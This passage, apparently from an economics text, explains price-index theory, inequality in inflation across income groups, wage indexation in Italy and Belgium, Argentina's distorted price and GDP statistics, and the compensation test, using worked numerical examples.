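Four of the tests are enough to single out the Fisher index. The index must be positive, pass time reversal, and stay the same if we swap the two baskets but not the prices. Dividing the change in spending by the index gives a measure of the change in quantities, which must stay the same if we swap the two sets of prices but not the baskets. Let *P* be the index and *P*′ the index after swapping only the prices. The last requirement can be rearranged to give *P* ÷ *P*′ = *P*_L × *P*_P. Swapping the baskets as well leaves *P*′ unchanged, and since both periods' data have now changed places, time reversal means that *P*′ = 1 ÷ *P*.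 So *P*² = *P*_L × *P*_P, and since *P* is positive, it is the Fisher index.

Sen's warning that a fully specified rule is one requirement away from an impossibility applies here. The extra requirement is circularity, which means that the index from January to March should equal the January-to-February index times the February-to-March index. No formula that uses only the two periods' prices and quantities and always gives a positive number can pass the circularity, identity and fixed-basket tests together. The first three steps of the proof follow Diewert and Shimizu, and January's figures stay fixed throughout.

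1. By circularity, the February-to-March index equals the January-to-March index divided by the January-to-February index.
2. Suppose prices are the same in February and March but people buy different things. By the identity test, the February-to-March index is 1, so the two indices that start in January are equal. What people buy in the later month therefore makes no difference to an index that starts in January.
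3. The February-to-March index is a ratio of two such indices, so it depends only on prices in February and March.
4. Now suppose beef rises from £1 to £4 and chicken stays at £1. If people buy one unit of each in both months, the fixed-basket test requires an index of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. If they buy one unit of beef and three of chicken in both months, it requires 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. The prices are the same in both cases, so the index cannot give both answers.

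Konüs and Byushgens showed in 1926 that if we keep circularity, add a few mild tests and drop the fixed-basket test, the only formula left is a weighted geometric average of the price changes, with constant weights. Fisher objected that constant weights are wrong in theory, because comparing 1913 with 1914 calls for different weights than comparing 1913 with 1915. Many national statistical offices have used a related compromise, pricing the same representative annual basket every month. Such an index passes circularity as long as the basket stays the same, but the basket gradually goes out of date.

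The tests are open to dispute. The Törnqvist index, which weights each price change by the average of its old and new spending shares, passes only 11 of the 20 tests in Diewert's list but ranks best on a different list. In ordinary data with smooth trends, it gives almost the same answer as the Fisher index, so the choice between them rarely matters much. The course notes *The axiomatic approach* advise choosing among conflicting tests according to what the index is for.

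### Prices that return to where they began

To keep the basket current, a statistical office can chain its index by comparing each month's prices with the previous month's and multiplying the results. Because most formulas fail circularity, the chained index can give the wrong overall price change.

Suppose two goods each take half of spending, and one halves in price. The Laspeyres index falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Shoppers then put 80 per cent of their spending into the cheaper good. When its price doubles again, the next link is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the chained index is 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35. Both prices are back where they began, but a payment tied to this index would have risen by 35 per cent. If shoppers return to their old spending pattern and the whole cycle repeats, the index rises to 1.82.

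A chained Fisher index would return to 1 in this example if purchases also returned to their old level as soon as the sale ended. But shoppers who have stocked up may buy very little for a while.

| Month | Price of A | Price of B | Units of A | Units of B | Chained Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | £1.00 | 10 | 10 | 1.000 |
| 2 (sale) | £0.50 | £1.00 | 32 | 4 | 0.645 |
| 3 | £1.00 | £1.00 | 2 | 10 | 0.905 |
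| 4 | £1.00 | £1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0.905 |

The formula uses the sale month's purchases for both the price cut and the price rise, but compares them with 10 units of A before the sale and only 2 just after it, so the price cut gets more weight than the price rise. By month 4 both prices and purchases are back to normal, but the index is still almost 10 per cent too low. Economists call this kind of error chain drift, and it is a practical problem now that statistical offices use scanner data from shop tills, where sales show up clearly.

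Diewert and Shimizu describe a remedy that compares many months at once. These multilateral methods largely remove the drift, but they make a comparison between two months depend on data from other months, which resembles giving up Arrow's independence condition. They also create a new difficulty, since the office has to decide how to link each new set of results, which includes the latest month, to the figures it has already published.

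### One index for every living standard

The Konüs formula contains a living standard, *u*, so the index generally differs from one living standard to another. In the beef and chicken example it is the same at every living standard, because a household with twice the income would buy twice as much of both. Economists call preferences homothetic when, at any given prices, people divide their spending in the same proportions whatever their income.

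A single index that holds at every living standard exists only if preferences are homothetic, meaning that people spend their money in the same proportions at all incomes. The classic treatment is *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (Samuelson and Swamy, 1974). Paul Samuelson's *Unification Theorem for the Two Basic Dualities of Homothetic Demand Theory* (1972) describes the homothetic case, in which an "unequivocal measure of real output" exists.

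If preferences are homothetic, the cost of a living standard *u* at prices *p* is *C*(*u*, *p*) = *u* × *c*(*p*), where *c*(*p*) is the cost of one unit of living standard. The *u* cancels in the index, leaving *c*(*p*¹) ÷ *c*(*p*⁰), which doesn't depend on the living standard.

Conversely, suppose one index holds at every living standard, and the price of food rises by 1 per cent. If a household spends 30 per cent of its budget on food, its cost of living rises by about 0.3 per cent. The index can be the same at every living standard only if the food share is too. The same argument applies to every other good and at any starting prices, so spending shares cannot depend on income.

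In practice, the proportions in which households divide their spending do change with income. In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel reported that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food, a pattern now called Engel's law. Diewert notes that the evidence contradicts the homothetic assumption for household spending as a whole, although it may be acceptable within a narrow group of products. For example, as people get richer, they might divide their bread spending among different kinds of bread in roughly the same proportions, even as bread takes up a smaller share of their total spending.

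Even a statistician who knew every household's preferences perfectly could not construct a single index that was right for all of them. The proof still allows a separate index for each living standard, so it rules out a universal deflator but does not show that real income is meaningless.

### What an average index does to a payment

Suppose food prices rise 10 per cent and the prices of services fall 5 per cent. A poor household spends 80 per cent of its budget on food and 20 per cent on services. A rich household spends three times as much in total, with 20 per cent going on food and 80 per cent on services. Ignoring substitution, the poor household's inflation is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 per cent, and the rich household's is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 per cent.

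An index based on total spending gives the rich household three times the weight, so it rises by (7 − 3 × 2) ÷ 4 = 0.25 per cent. If both households receive a payment tied to this index, the payment's purchasing power changes as follows.

| Household | Own inflation | Change in the payment | Change in its purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 7% | 0.25% | −6.3% |
| Rich | −2% | 0.25% | +2.3% |

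Counting the two households equally raises average inflation to 2.5 per cent, but the poor household still loses 4.2 per cent.

The same difficulty affects claims about future wages. According to the summary by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) in *Discussion*, the economist Pascual Restrepo argues in *We Won't be Missed* that artificial general intelligence could decouple economic growth from human labour. Money wages alone would not show how this affected workers' living standards. Suppose wages fall by 10 per cent, services become 20 per cent cheaper, and food prices do not change. If a worker spends 80 per cent of the household budget on services and the rest on food, costs fall by 16 per cent and purchasing power rises by about 7 per cent. If a worker spends 20 per cent on services and the rest on food, costs fall by 4 per cent and purchasing power falls by about 6 per cent.

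### Sixty-four years of American prices

In practice, the size of these differences depends on whether the prices of necessities and luxuries change at different rates. In *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, Jaravel and Lashkari (2023) linked detailed series from the US consumer price index to the government's survey of household spending. This gave them price changes and spending shares across the income distribution from 1955 to 2019.

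Prices rose by 700 per cent over the period for households at the top of the distribution and by 875 per cent for those at the bottom, or about 3.3 and 3.6 per cent a year. This annual gap is much smaller than in the example above, but over the whole period a payment that kept pace with the top group's prices would have lost 18 per cent of its purchasing power for the bottom group. Over a five-year parliament, the same gap would amount to about 1.6 per cent. That could matter for a pledge like the British one, which the government can keep with any increase.

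Jaravel and Lashkari also asked how much average living standards had grown. They define a household's real consumption as what its living standard would cost at the prices of a chosen base year. In the base year, this is what the household spends. They then calculate a price index for each income group between that year and an adjacent year, and estimate how the index varies with spending. They use this estimate to correct the usual calculation for that year, and repeat the procedure year by year. They assume that households with the same observable characteristics have the same preferences, but not that those preferences follow a particular formula. In a simulation where they knew the true preferences, the method recovered real consumption accurately.

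With 2019 as the base year, the conventional method gives growth in real consumption since 1955 of 270 per cent, or 2.07 per cent a year. The corrected figure is 232 per cent, or 1.89 per cent a year. The conventional method underestimates real consumption in 1955 by about 11.5 per cent, because households were poorer then and bought more necessities, which were relatively cheap. The correction of 0.18 percentage points a year is larger than the 0.11-point difference between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices over the same period. For long comparisons, differences in spending between income levels therefore matter at least as much as the better-known problem of substitution.

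The direction of the correction depends on the base year. Suppose the living standard of the poor household above costs £100 at the old prices and £107 at the new ones, while the rich household's costs £300 and £294. A household that moves from the lower standard to the higher one triples its real consumption at the old prices (300 ÷ 100) but increases it only 2.75-fold at the new ones (294 ÷ 107). Both figures are correct, so a target such as "triple real income in a generation" is incomplete unless the base year is specified. With these numbers, the choice of base year decides whether the target has been met.

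### When tastes change

All of these calculations assume that people's tastes stay the same. If tastes change, a "given standard of living" no longer has one meaning, since people may rank the same two baskets differently before and after the change.

In *Welfare and Output with Taste Shocks and Income Effects* (2021), the economists David Baqaee and Ariel Burstein ask how much money a consumer would have needed at an earlier date to be as well off as with the choices available later. They point out that a chained index can measure this amount if demand is stable and homothetic. When tastes change, they judge both situations by the same tastes, such as today's.

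Suppose a craze for cycling raises bicycles from 10 to 30 per cent of spending while their price rises by 20 per cent and other prices stay the same. For people with today's tastes, who would want to spend 30 per cent on bicycles at either date, the cost of living has risen by 0.3 × 20 = 6 per cent. An index that averages the old and new shares gives only 4 per cent. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Demand Instability* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2021) provides evidence that demand for everyday consumer goods tends to shift towards products whose prices are rising. Chained indices therefore understate inflation for people with today's tastes. If demand had shifted towards products that were getting cheaper, the indices would overstate it.

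Their published version, *Welfare and Output With Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (2023), also covers the long run. Productivity tends to grow slowly in many services, so overall growth slows as spending moves towards them, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Burstein find that this effect matters twice as much for their preferred measure of welfare when rising incomes or changing tastes, rather than changing prices, cause the shift in spending. Using the Covid-19 recession, they show that real consumption and real GDP are unreliable measures of welfare when tastes are changing. This is a problem for governments that judge living standards by those two measures.

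### Where an approximate index is good enough

Many useful calculations are still possible without a universal index. If a government raises a household's income in line with its own Laspeyres index, the household can still afford its old basket, so it cannot be worse off, whatever its preferences. In the beef and chicken example, £50 is certain to be enough.

Purchases can also show that a household is worse off. If the same household has only £30 after the price rise, it will buy 3.75 units of beef and 15 of chicken. At the old prices that basket would have cost £18.75. The household had £20 then and chose something else, so it must be worse off now, provided that its tastes have not changed. Between £32 and £50, neither argument shows whether the household is better or worse off. The true break-even point is £40, but finding it requires knowing the household's preferences. Richard Blundell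 and co-authors used similar reasoning in 2003 to derive upper and lower bounds on the true cost of living.

The range from £32 to £50 is wide because the price of beef quadrupled. When prices change by more ordinary amounts, the bounds can be very close, as the American gap of 0.11 percentage points a year suggests. An index for a group of similar households should therefore be good enough for raising a benefit each year, or for checking whether pensioners' incomes have kept up with the prices they pay. Jaravel and Lashkari suggest using their approach to adjust the poverty line and to target welfare benefits more efficiently. The British Office for National Statistics already publishes separate cost indices for retired households and for renters.

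A group index still hides differences within the group. Two pensioners with the same income may face very different increases in living costs if one heats with oil and the other with gas. Smaller groups would help, but each would contain fewer households in the spending survey, making its index less reliable. A government that promises to protect "low-income pensioners as a group" can measure fairly accurately whether it has succeeded. If it promises to protect every pensioner, it needs either a separate calculation for each household or payments large enough to cover the worst-hit households, which will overcompensate most of the others.

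## Tying wages and bonds to a price index: Italy, Belgium and Argentina

A government with a good enough price index can use it to check whether incomes have kept up with prices. It can also write a rule that raises wages, pensions or bond payments automatically when the published index rises, which economists call indexation. The rule is easy to state (if prices rise 4 per cent, pay rises 4 per cent), but it amounts to a promise of a fixed amount of output, and the economy may not produce enough for every such promise to be kept.

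### Three claims on a smaller output

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go to wages, 20 to pensions and 20 to profits. Imported energy then becomes more expensive, and the country has to send more of its output abroad to pay for it, which leaves 95 units to share. If indexation fully protects wages and pensions, and owners insist on their usual profits, the claims still add up to 100, so the country can satisfy any two of the three groups but not all of them.

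If owners absorb the loss, profits fall by a quarter, from 20 to 15. If they can raise prices instead, the conflict turns into inflation. At a starting price of 1 per unit, wages and pensions total 80 in money, and they stay there until the next adjustment. To keep 20 units of profit, firms need a price *P* at which 95*P* − 80 = 20*P*. That gives *P* = 80 ÷ 75, a rise of 6.7 per cent, and wages and pensions now buy only 75 units. At the next adjustment, indexation raises them by 6.7 per cent, firms raise prices by another 6.7 per cent, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With one adjustment a year, inflation is 6.7 per cent. With one every quarter, it is 29 per cent a year, and workers and pensioners still fall back to 75 units as soon as firms respond.

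If indexation passes on only half of each price rise, the successive rises are 6.7, 3.3 and 1.7 per cent, and prices level off about 14 per cent higher. The spiral stops because workers and pensioners have accepted the loss. All this assumes that the central bank supplies enough money for people to keep buying 95 units at ever higher prices. If it doesn't, sales and jobs fall.

### Why the best degree of indexation is partial

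Jo Anna Gray's *Wage Indexation: A Macroeconomic Approach* (1976) and Stanley Fischer's *Wage Indexation and Macroeconomic Stability* (1977), both American papers, analyse how indexation affects output and jobs. In both models, workers and firms agree on a wage contract before they know what will happen to the economy, and firms then decide how many people to employ.

In a simplified model, total spending moves in line with the money supply. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to prices, firms cut employment by 2 per cent. Each 1 per cent fall in employment lowers output by half a per cent.

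Suppose first that the money supply turns out 4 per cent lower than expected. Spending falls and prices start to fall with it. Without indexation, money wages stay the same, so labour becomes more expensive relative to what firms sell, and firms cut jobs. Prices and output each fall by 2 per cent. With full indexation, wages fall in step with prices, so real labour costs do not rise and output does not change.

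Suppose productivity turns out 2 per cent lower. Output falls and prices rise. Without indexation, the price rise cuts real wages by 2 per cent, which matches the fall in what each worker produces, so firms keep everyone on. With full indexation, real wages stay the same although each worker produces less, so firms cut employment by 4 per cent and output falls twice as far as it would without indexation.

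| Degree of indexation | Output after the monetary shock | Output after the productivity shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2% | −2% |
| Half | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Full | 0% | −4% |

If *m* and *a* are the unexpected percentage changes in money and productivity, and λ is the share of each price rise that the contract adds to wages, output changes by

$$y=\frac{2a+(1-\lambda)m}{2-\lambda}.$$

Gray's standard of comparison is the output that the economy would produce if everyone could renegotiate wages at once. If the number of people who want to work does not depend on pay, that output simply changes by *a*. When the two kinds of shock are independent, the value of λ that keeps output closest to this standard (in the sense of the smallest average squared gap) is

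$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+2\sigma_a^2},$$

where σ² is the variance of each shock. Full indexation is best if all shocks are monetary, and none is best if all are real. With equal variances the best share is one third. The 2 in the formula comes from the numbers in this example, but the conclusion that partial indexation is best when both kinds of shock occur does not depend on them.

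More expensive imported energy acts much like a fall in productivity, so indexation does most damage to employment in the circumstances that make workers want it. A better rule would separate the two causes, for instance by leaving imported energy out of the index, but it would then no longer protect anyone from higher energy prices. Gray and Fischer were also judging indexation by how steady it keeps output, which is a different objective from protecting real income. In the worst case in the table, 96 workers in 100 keep their jobs with no loss of purchasing power, and the other four lose theirs. A union might reasonably prefer that to a 2 per cent pay cut for everyone, particularly if unemployment benefits are generous.

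### Italy's flat-rate escalator

In 1975 the Italian employers' federation Confindustria and the main unions agreed that the country's wage-indexation scheme, the *scala mobile* (escalator), would give every employee the same number of lire for each point that the price index rose. Leonardi, Pellizzari and Tabasso explain that the scheme raised base pay each quarter and compressed earnings from the bottom, much as a rising minimum wage would.

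If the index starts at 100 and each further point adds 6,000 lire to monthly pay, everyone earns an extra 600,000 lire a month once prices have doubled.

| Monthly pay at the start | Monthly pay after prices double | Change in purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 lire | 1,000,000 lire | +25% |
| 600,000 lire | 1,200,000 lire | 0% |
| 1,200,000 lire | 1,800,000 lire | −25% |

The best-paid worker used to earn three times as much as the worst-paid and now earns 1.8 times as much. Italian prices did roughly double between 1975 and 1980, although negotiated rises came on top of the escalator and could restore some of the pay differences. As a specification of "protect real wages", the flat rate is right for only one level of pay. It makes more sense as a rule with two objectives, protection and equality, whose relative importance depended on the inflation rate, so a rise in oil prices led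 to more equality without anyone having to vote for it.

Manacorda (2004), in *Can the Scala Mobile Explain the Fall and Rise of Earnings Inequality*, used individual records from an Italian household survey for 1977 to 1993 to examine how much the escalator contributed to changes in earnings inequality. Inequality fell at first and then rose from the mid-1980s, and the escalator's potential to equalise pay weakened over the same period. The timing fits an effect of the escalator, but pay compression stopped around 1982–83, when inflation was also slowing, firms were restructuring and adopting computers, and the unions were losing political support. Erickson and Ichino found the evidence consistent with union-backed reforms having compressed pay in the 1970s, but could not definitively separate the effects of institutions from those of market forces, technology and politics.

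Critics blamed the escalator for keeping inflation going. An oil shock or a devaluation raised prices, wages followed within a quarter, and firms raised prices again. Critics also complained that skilled workers had little reason to train or take on responsibility because inflation shrank their pay advantage each year.

The unions had a serious case too. The escalator covered workers in small firms who had little bargaining power, and it spared both sides a fight over every price rise. It also responded only to price rises that had already happened, so it could not have started the inflation. That last argument is correct but incomplete, because in the example more expensive imports start the inflation and full indexation keeps it from dying away.

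The economist Ezio Tarantelli proposed keeping indexation but breaking the spiral by fixing the coming year's increases in advance, according to an inflation target. In February 1984 Bettino Craxi's government issued a decree that limited the increases for that year. Two of the three big union confederations accepted it, but the communist majority in the largest, the CGIL, did not, and the Communist Party forced a referendum on restoring the lost points. In June 1985 about 54 per cent of voters chose to keep the cut. In July 1992 the government, employers and unions agreed to end the escalator.

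Inflation fell from about 15 per cent in 1983 to about 6 per cent in 1986. The decree does not explain all of the fall, because the oil price collapsed in 1986 and Italy was also trying to hold its exchange rate steady against the German mark. Most Italian households lived on wages or pensions, yet a majority of voters in the referendum rejected more indexation, possibly because they had come to doubt that it made them better off.

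### Belgium's health index and the 2026 cap

Belgium still indexes almost all wages, using a "health index" designed to filter out some price shocks. This is the consumer price index without alcohol, tobacco and motor fuel. Wages therefore aren't adjusted to compensate drivers for higher petrol prices, but the index does include household gas and electricity.

Civil servants' pay and people's benefits rise by 2 per cent when the four-month average of the health index passes a threshold, although The Brussels Times' *Salaries of Belgian employees expected to increase this summer* (2026) notes that they wait three months for the money. In the private sector, some industries adjust pay every month or two, while the largest group of white-collar workers gets one increase each January. If prices rise steadily by 4 per cent over a year, that group's pay is on average about 2 per cent behind prices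 until the next January.

The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the system. DLA Piper's *Belgium approves temporary exemption to automatic indexation of remuneration* reports that the high inflation of 2021 and 2022 led to indexation of more than 10 per cent. The big white-collar group received a single rise of about 11 per cent in January 2023. Their pay caught up with the index up to a year late, and employers had to fund the whole increase at once.

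A second Belgian law counteracts indexation by limiting how much wages may rise compared with those in nearby countries, so that Belgian firms stay competitive. According to The Brussels Times' *Wages set to grow just 0.89% this year*, pay rose rapidly after the pandemic, and further increases then had to wait for neighbouring countries to catch up. Wages are expected to grow 0.89% after inflation in 2026. Indexation thus protected existing living standards quite well, but the competitiveness law left little room to improve them.

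In late May 2026 Belgium's parliament approved a cap on indexation, known as the *centenindex*, which the government defended as a way to cut the budget deficit. Belga's *Belgium approves controversial wage index reform and pension changes* gives the limits as €4,000 of gross monthly pay and €2,000 of monthly pension or benefit, for one round from June 2026 and another from 2028.

The €4,000 cap applies only to the first 2 percentage points of a rise, and anything beyond 2 per cent applies to the whole salary. DLA Piper's *Belgium introduces major reforms to automatic wage indexation* gives the example of someone on €10,000 a month who, with indexation of 2.2 per cent, gets €100 (€80 plus €20) instead of €220. In each round, a worker earning more than €4,000 loses 2 per cent of the part of their salary above that amount. The loss continues because future increases start from a lower salary.

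According to Mondaq's *Centenindex Goedgekeurd Door Het Federaal Parlement*, the cap would apply as early as summer 2026 in industries that index pay in the summer, such as metal and construction. It applied to civil servants and benefit recipients in September, when The Brussels Times' *Civil servant salaries and social benefits to be adjusted* reported maximum gains of €80 and €40 a month, respectively. The white-collar group follows in January 2027. The Brussels Times' *More than one million workers in Belgium to see pay rise* reports an expected increase of 4.41 per cent, still to be confirmed, which would work out as follows.

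| Gross monthly pay | Full indexation | With the cap | Rise with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | €132.30 | €132.30 | 4.41% |
| €5,000 | €220.50 | €200.50 | 4.01% |
| €10,000 | €441.00 | €321.00 | 3.21% |

This moves Belgium some way towards the Italian flat rate, since higher earners get a smaller percentage. Employers have to pass part of what they save to the social security office. The Federal Planning Bureau, the government's forecasting body, estimates that the change will save the federal government €1.2 billion by 2030, reduce household disposable income by 0.35 per cent and have almost no effect on GDP or employment, according to The Brussels Times' *Federal Government to save €1.2 billion by limiting indexation*.

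Critics call the cap a hidden "index jump", the Belgian term for skipping an indexation. Neither employers nor unions like it, and by September they were negotiating alternatives. According to Mondaq, the government dropped an earlier version of the cap, with no indexation at all above €4,000, because it could have treated part-time and full-time workers differently.

### Argentina's consumer price index

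Belgium's government changed what it would pay for a given rise in the index, while Argentina's changed the index itself. Argentine inflation had passed 12 per cent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls had failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index.

Many economists suspected manipulation, but the government dismissed their estimates as based on small, unrepresentative samples. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, avoided this objection by collecting prices from supermarket websites, where the government could not interfere. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the daily price of every product at a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. He averaged the price changes within each category, combined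 the categories using official weights where he could, and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

| Country | Average annual inflation, online | Average annual inflation, official |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The online index also tracked official inflation in Brazil and Colombia, so a general problem with online prices cannot explain the Argentine gap. The choice of shop does not explain it either, because Cavallo got similar results from a second, online-only supermarket with richer customers. An index of only the goods under price controls gave similar results too. He also priced the official basket of basic foods and found a rise of 91 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the official figures.

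Strangely, the official index followed the monthly pattern of online inflation more closely in Argentina than in any of the other countries, and Cavallo could reproduce it closely by taking one third of the online rate. He suspects that officials altered the totals at the end of the calculation, a step that only a handful of people would see, and left the thousands of individual prices alone.

This mattered to investors who held Argentine bonds linked to the official index. Suppose a bond worth 100 pesos followed official supermarket prices, which rose 35 per cent over the period, and so ended at 135 pesos. Online prices more than doubled, so the holder would have needed at least 200 pesos to buy the same goods. The bond would have lost about a third of its purchasing power even though the government followed the contract's formula exactly. This example gives only a rough idea of the scale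 of the loss, because the real bonds followed the full consumer price index and Cavallo's data cover only about half of that index by weight.

Some economists think the government understated inflation to pay less on these bonds. Cavallo finds it more likely that officials wanted to hide a rise in inflation that they thought was temporary, and then found it harder and harder to admit. In 2011 and 2012 the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent a year, far more than its own index justified. It also threatened economists who published their own inflation estimates with large fines and jail.

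### Securities linked to Argentina's growth

Understating inflation can also cost a government money if, like Argentina, it has sold securities that pay out when growth is high. Statisticians calculate real GDP by removing price rises from the value of output, so if they remove too little, growth looks too high. Cavallo estimated that using online prices would have lowered Argentina's measured real growth rate in early 2011 from the official 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

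Argentina's GDP-linked securities date from the restructuring that followed its default in 2001. In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), the trial judgment in a later dispute over them, Mr Justice Picken recounts that some creditors thought the government's forecast of 3 per cent long-term growth was too low, and the securities let them bet on faster growth. A table set a level of real GDP for every year to 2034. Holders would receive a payment for any year in which GDP exceeded the level in the table and grew faster than the rate the table implied, until total payments reached 48 cents for each euro of face value. By the time of the trial, Argentina had paid about US$10 billion.

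The table was in 1993 prices. Statisticians update base prices as an economy changes, and this can alter measured growth as well as the level of GDP. Suppose a country makes 10 phones and 100 loaves one year, and 12 phones and 100 loaves the next. If a phone is worth five loaves at the old prices, output measured in loaves rises from 150 to 160, or 6.7 per cent. If it is worth one loaf at the new prices, output rises from 110 to 112, or 1.8 per cent. Argentina's economy grew by 6.76 per cent in 2008 at 1993 prices, but by 3.10 per cent at 2004 prices.

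In March 2014 INDEC published GDP for 2013 at 2004 prices, which showed growth of 2.93 per cent. The contract's formula for converting the table to the new prices multiplied each year's figure by GDP at the new prices and divided it by GDP at 1993 prices. Argentina read this as a single conversion using the ratio for 2012. This left the growth required for payment in 2013 at 3.22 per cent, so no payment was due. Four investment funds and companies read it as a fresh conversion each year, using that year's ratio. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the restructuring for Argentina, calculated in 2014 that this reading lowered the required growth to about 1.38 per cent, so payment was due.

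The second reading has a neat consequence. Let *T* be the table's figure for a year, *A* actual GDP at the new prices and *B* actual GDP at 1993 prices. The growth condition is then

$$\frac{A_{2013}}{A_{2012}}>\frac{T_{2013}A_{2013}/B_{2013}}{T_{2012}A_{2012}/B_{2012}},\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad\frac{B_{2013}}{B_{2012}}>\frac{T_{2013}}{T_{2012}}.$$

The new prices cancel out. Investors get paid exactly when they would have been paid had Argentina never changed its base year. (Nielsen's figure implies growth of about 4.8 per cent at 1993 prices.)

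Picken found for the investors and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion to all the holders. Lord Justice Popplewell (2024) upheld the decision on appeal in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, mainly because the formula referred to "constant 1993 prices" and to each year's own GDP. He accepted that Argentina's version would have been sensible to agree, and in some respects better. The investors' version obliges Argentina to keep producing an obsolete statistic until the securities expire, which the experts agreed no statistical office in the world had ever done.

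But he also saw a good reason for investors to want it. INDEC had already published the first three quarters of 2013 at 1993 prices and had the data for the fourth. If it had changed the base a year later, Argentina would have owed the money on its own reading of the contract. The investors had separately accused Argentina of producing the figures in bad faith. Neither court ruled on this, so the case does not show that anyone manipulated the GDP data. Argentina won a parallel case in New York, according to MDZ's *Argentina perdió en Reino Unido y podría enfrentar embargos*, which also reports that the UK Supreme Court declined to hear the London case in October 2024.

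### Keeping the measure out of the payer's hands

Both Argentine episodes support the condition that whoever pays an indexed sum must not control the index. The crudest way to control it is to invent figures, but Popplewell observes that even an honest government chooses which goods and services to count, how to weight them and when to change the base year. English law would imply a term against making these choices improperly or irrationally, but he points out that the payer could still choose the cheapest of several legitimate options.

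One remedy is to freeze the method. Popplewell cites a 2004 paper by Eduardo Borensztein and Paolo Mauro that recommended basing each payment on GDP as estimated on a set date and ignoring later revisions. That year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments could maintain their old GDP series until the contracts ended. Freezing the method protects investors from a change that suits the government, but the measure describes the economy less accurately every year. The alternative is to let an independent office update the measure, accepting that its updates will sometimes move money from one side to the other.

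Independent statistics do not stop a government from changing the payment rule itself. Belgium's federal government, which pays civil servants and pensioners, limited their increases without changing the health index. It had to do so in public, so a Belgian on €5,000 a month can work out that the cap costs €20 a month. Argentine bondholders in 2010 could not learn the size of their loss from any official source.

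A court order may not take control of the figures away from the payer either. Argentina has now published GDP at 1993 prices for 2014 to 2024, as the London court required. In March 2026 the investors went back to court, claiming about €1.58 billion for three more years on top of some €1.6 billion still unpaid from the first case. *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), issued by their lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, says that the new series starts 12.5 per cent below the level the court had found for 2013. The court has yet to test the investors' claim, but the dispute is possible because the debtor still compiles the figures.

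## Compensating people who lose from trade or automation

Full indexation failed in the energy example because output had fallen while the claims on it had not. Trade and new technology usually raise a country's total income, so the winners gain more than the losers lose, and a government might promise to use some of that gain to keep anyone's real income from falling. But the government has to find out who lost and how much, and people can gain by exaggerating their losses.

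### The compensation test and Scitovsky's reversal

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a way to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off than before. Hicks asked instead whether the losers could afford to pay the winners to give up the policy. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. The test appealed to economists who, like Robbins, did not want to compare one person's well-being with another's.

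Kaldor's compensation test requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether they should. Sen objected that if the winners do pay, nobody has lost and the test is unnecessary, and if they don't, the fact that they could have paid doesn't help the losers.

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky also found a logical problem. A change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose Ann and Ben live on bread and cheese. Both would rather have one of each than two of the same, but if they can have only one item, Ann prefers a loaf and Ben a cheese. Opening to trade lets the country swap one loaf for one cheese abroad, and the new prices favour Ben.

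| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| With trade | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

Trade passes the test. If Ben gave Ann one of his cheeses, she would have one of each, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would have one cheese, as he did before trade. Once trade is open, a proposal to ban it also passes. Ann would go back to two loaves and Ben to one cheese. If Ann then gave Ben a loaf, he would have one of each, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would have one loaf, as she does with trade.

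Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. This prevents two options from each beating the other, but William Gorman showed in 1955 that the stricter test can still produce a cycle among several options. The contradiction disappears if the winners actually compensate the losers, because once somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, reversing the change must hurt someone.

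Analysts often apply the compensation test by adding up the amounts of money that would offset each household's gain or loss. According to *The Use of the Compensation Principle in Evaluating the Efficiency Costs*, the correct criterion is a weighted average instead of a simple sum, and it can depend on which households bear the costs. So even if a policy's total is positive, the winners may not gain enough to compensate all the losers.

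### When the government cannot see the losses

Suppose a new technology raises firms' profits by 4,000. Of 1,000 workers, 200 lose 10 each and the other 800 lose nothing. Full compensation costs 2,000, half of what the firms gain. But if the government cannot observe losses and pays 10 to anyone who claims to have lost that much, all 1,000 workers are better off claiming. If they all do, the bill is 10,000, two and a half times the firms' gain.

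Sharing the whole 4,000 equally would give each worker 4, leaving each of the 200 losers 6 short of the 10 they lost. By the revelation principle, a better-designed questionnaire would not help, because the other 800 workers could also give any answer that earns a real loser 10.

The government could instead predict losses from things it can check, such as occupation, age and region. In this example the firms' gain exceeds the workers' losses by 2,000, or 2 per worker. If the predictions are right on average and never underestimate anyone's loss by more than 2, the government can pay each worker the predicted loss plus 2. That costs 4,000, which is the firms' entire gain, and leaves nobody worse off. But if the predictions might underestimate somebody's loss by 5, and the government cannot tell whose, it has to add 5 to every payment, and the cost rises to 7,000.

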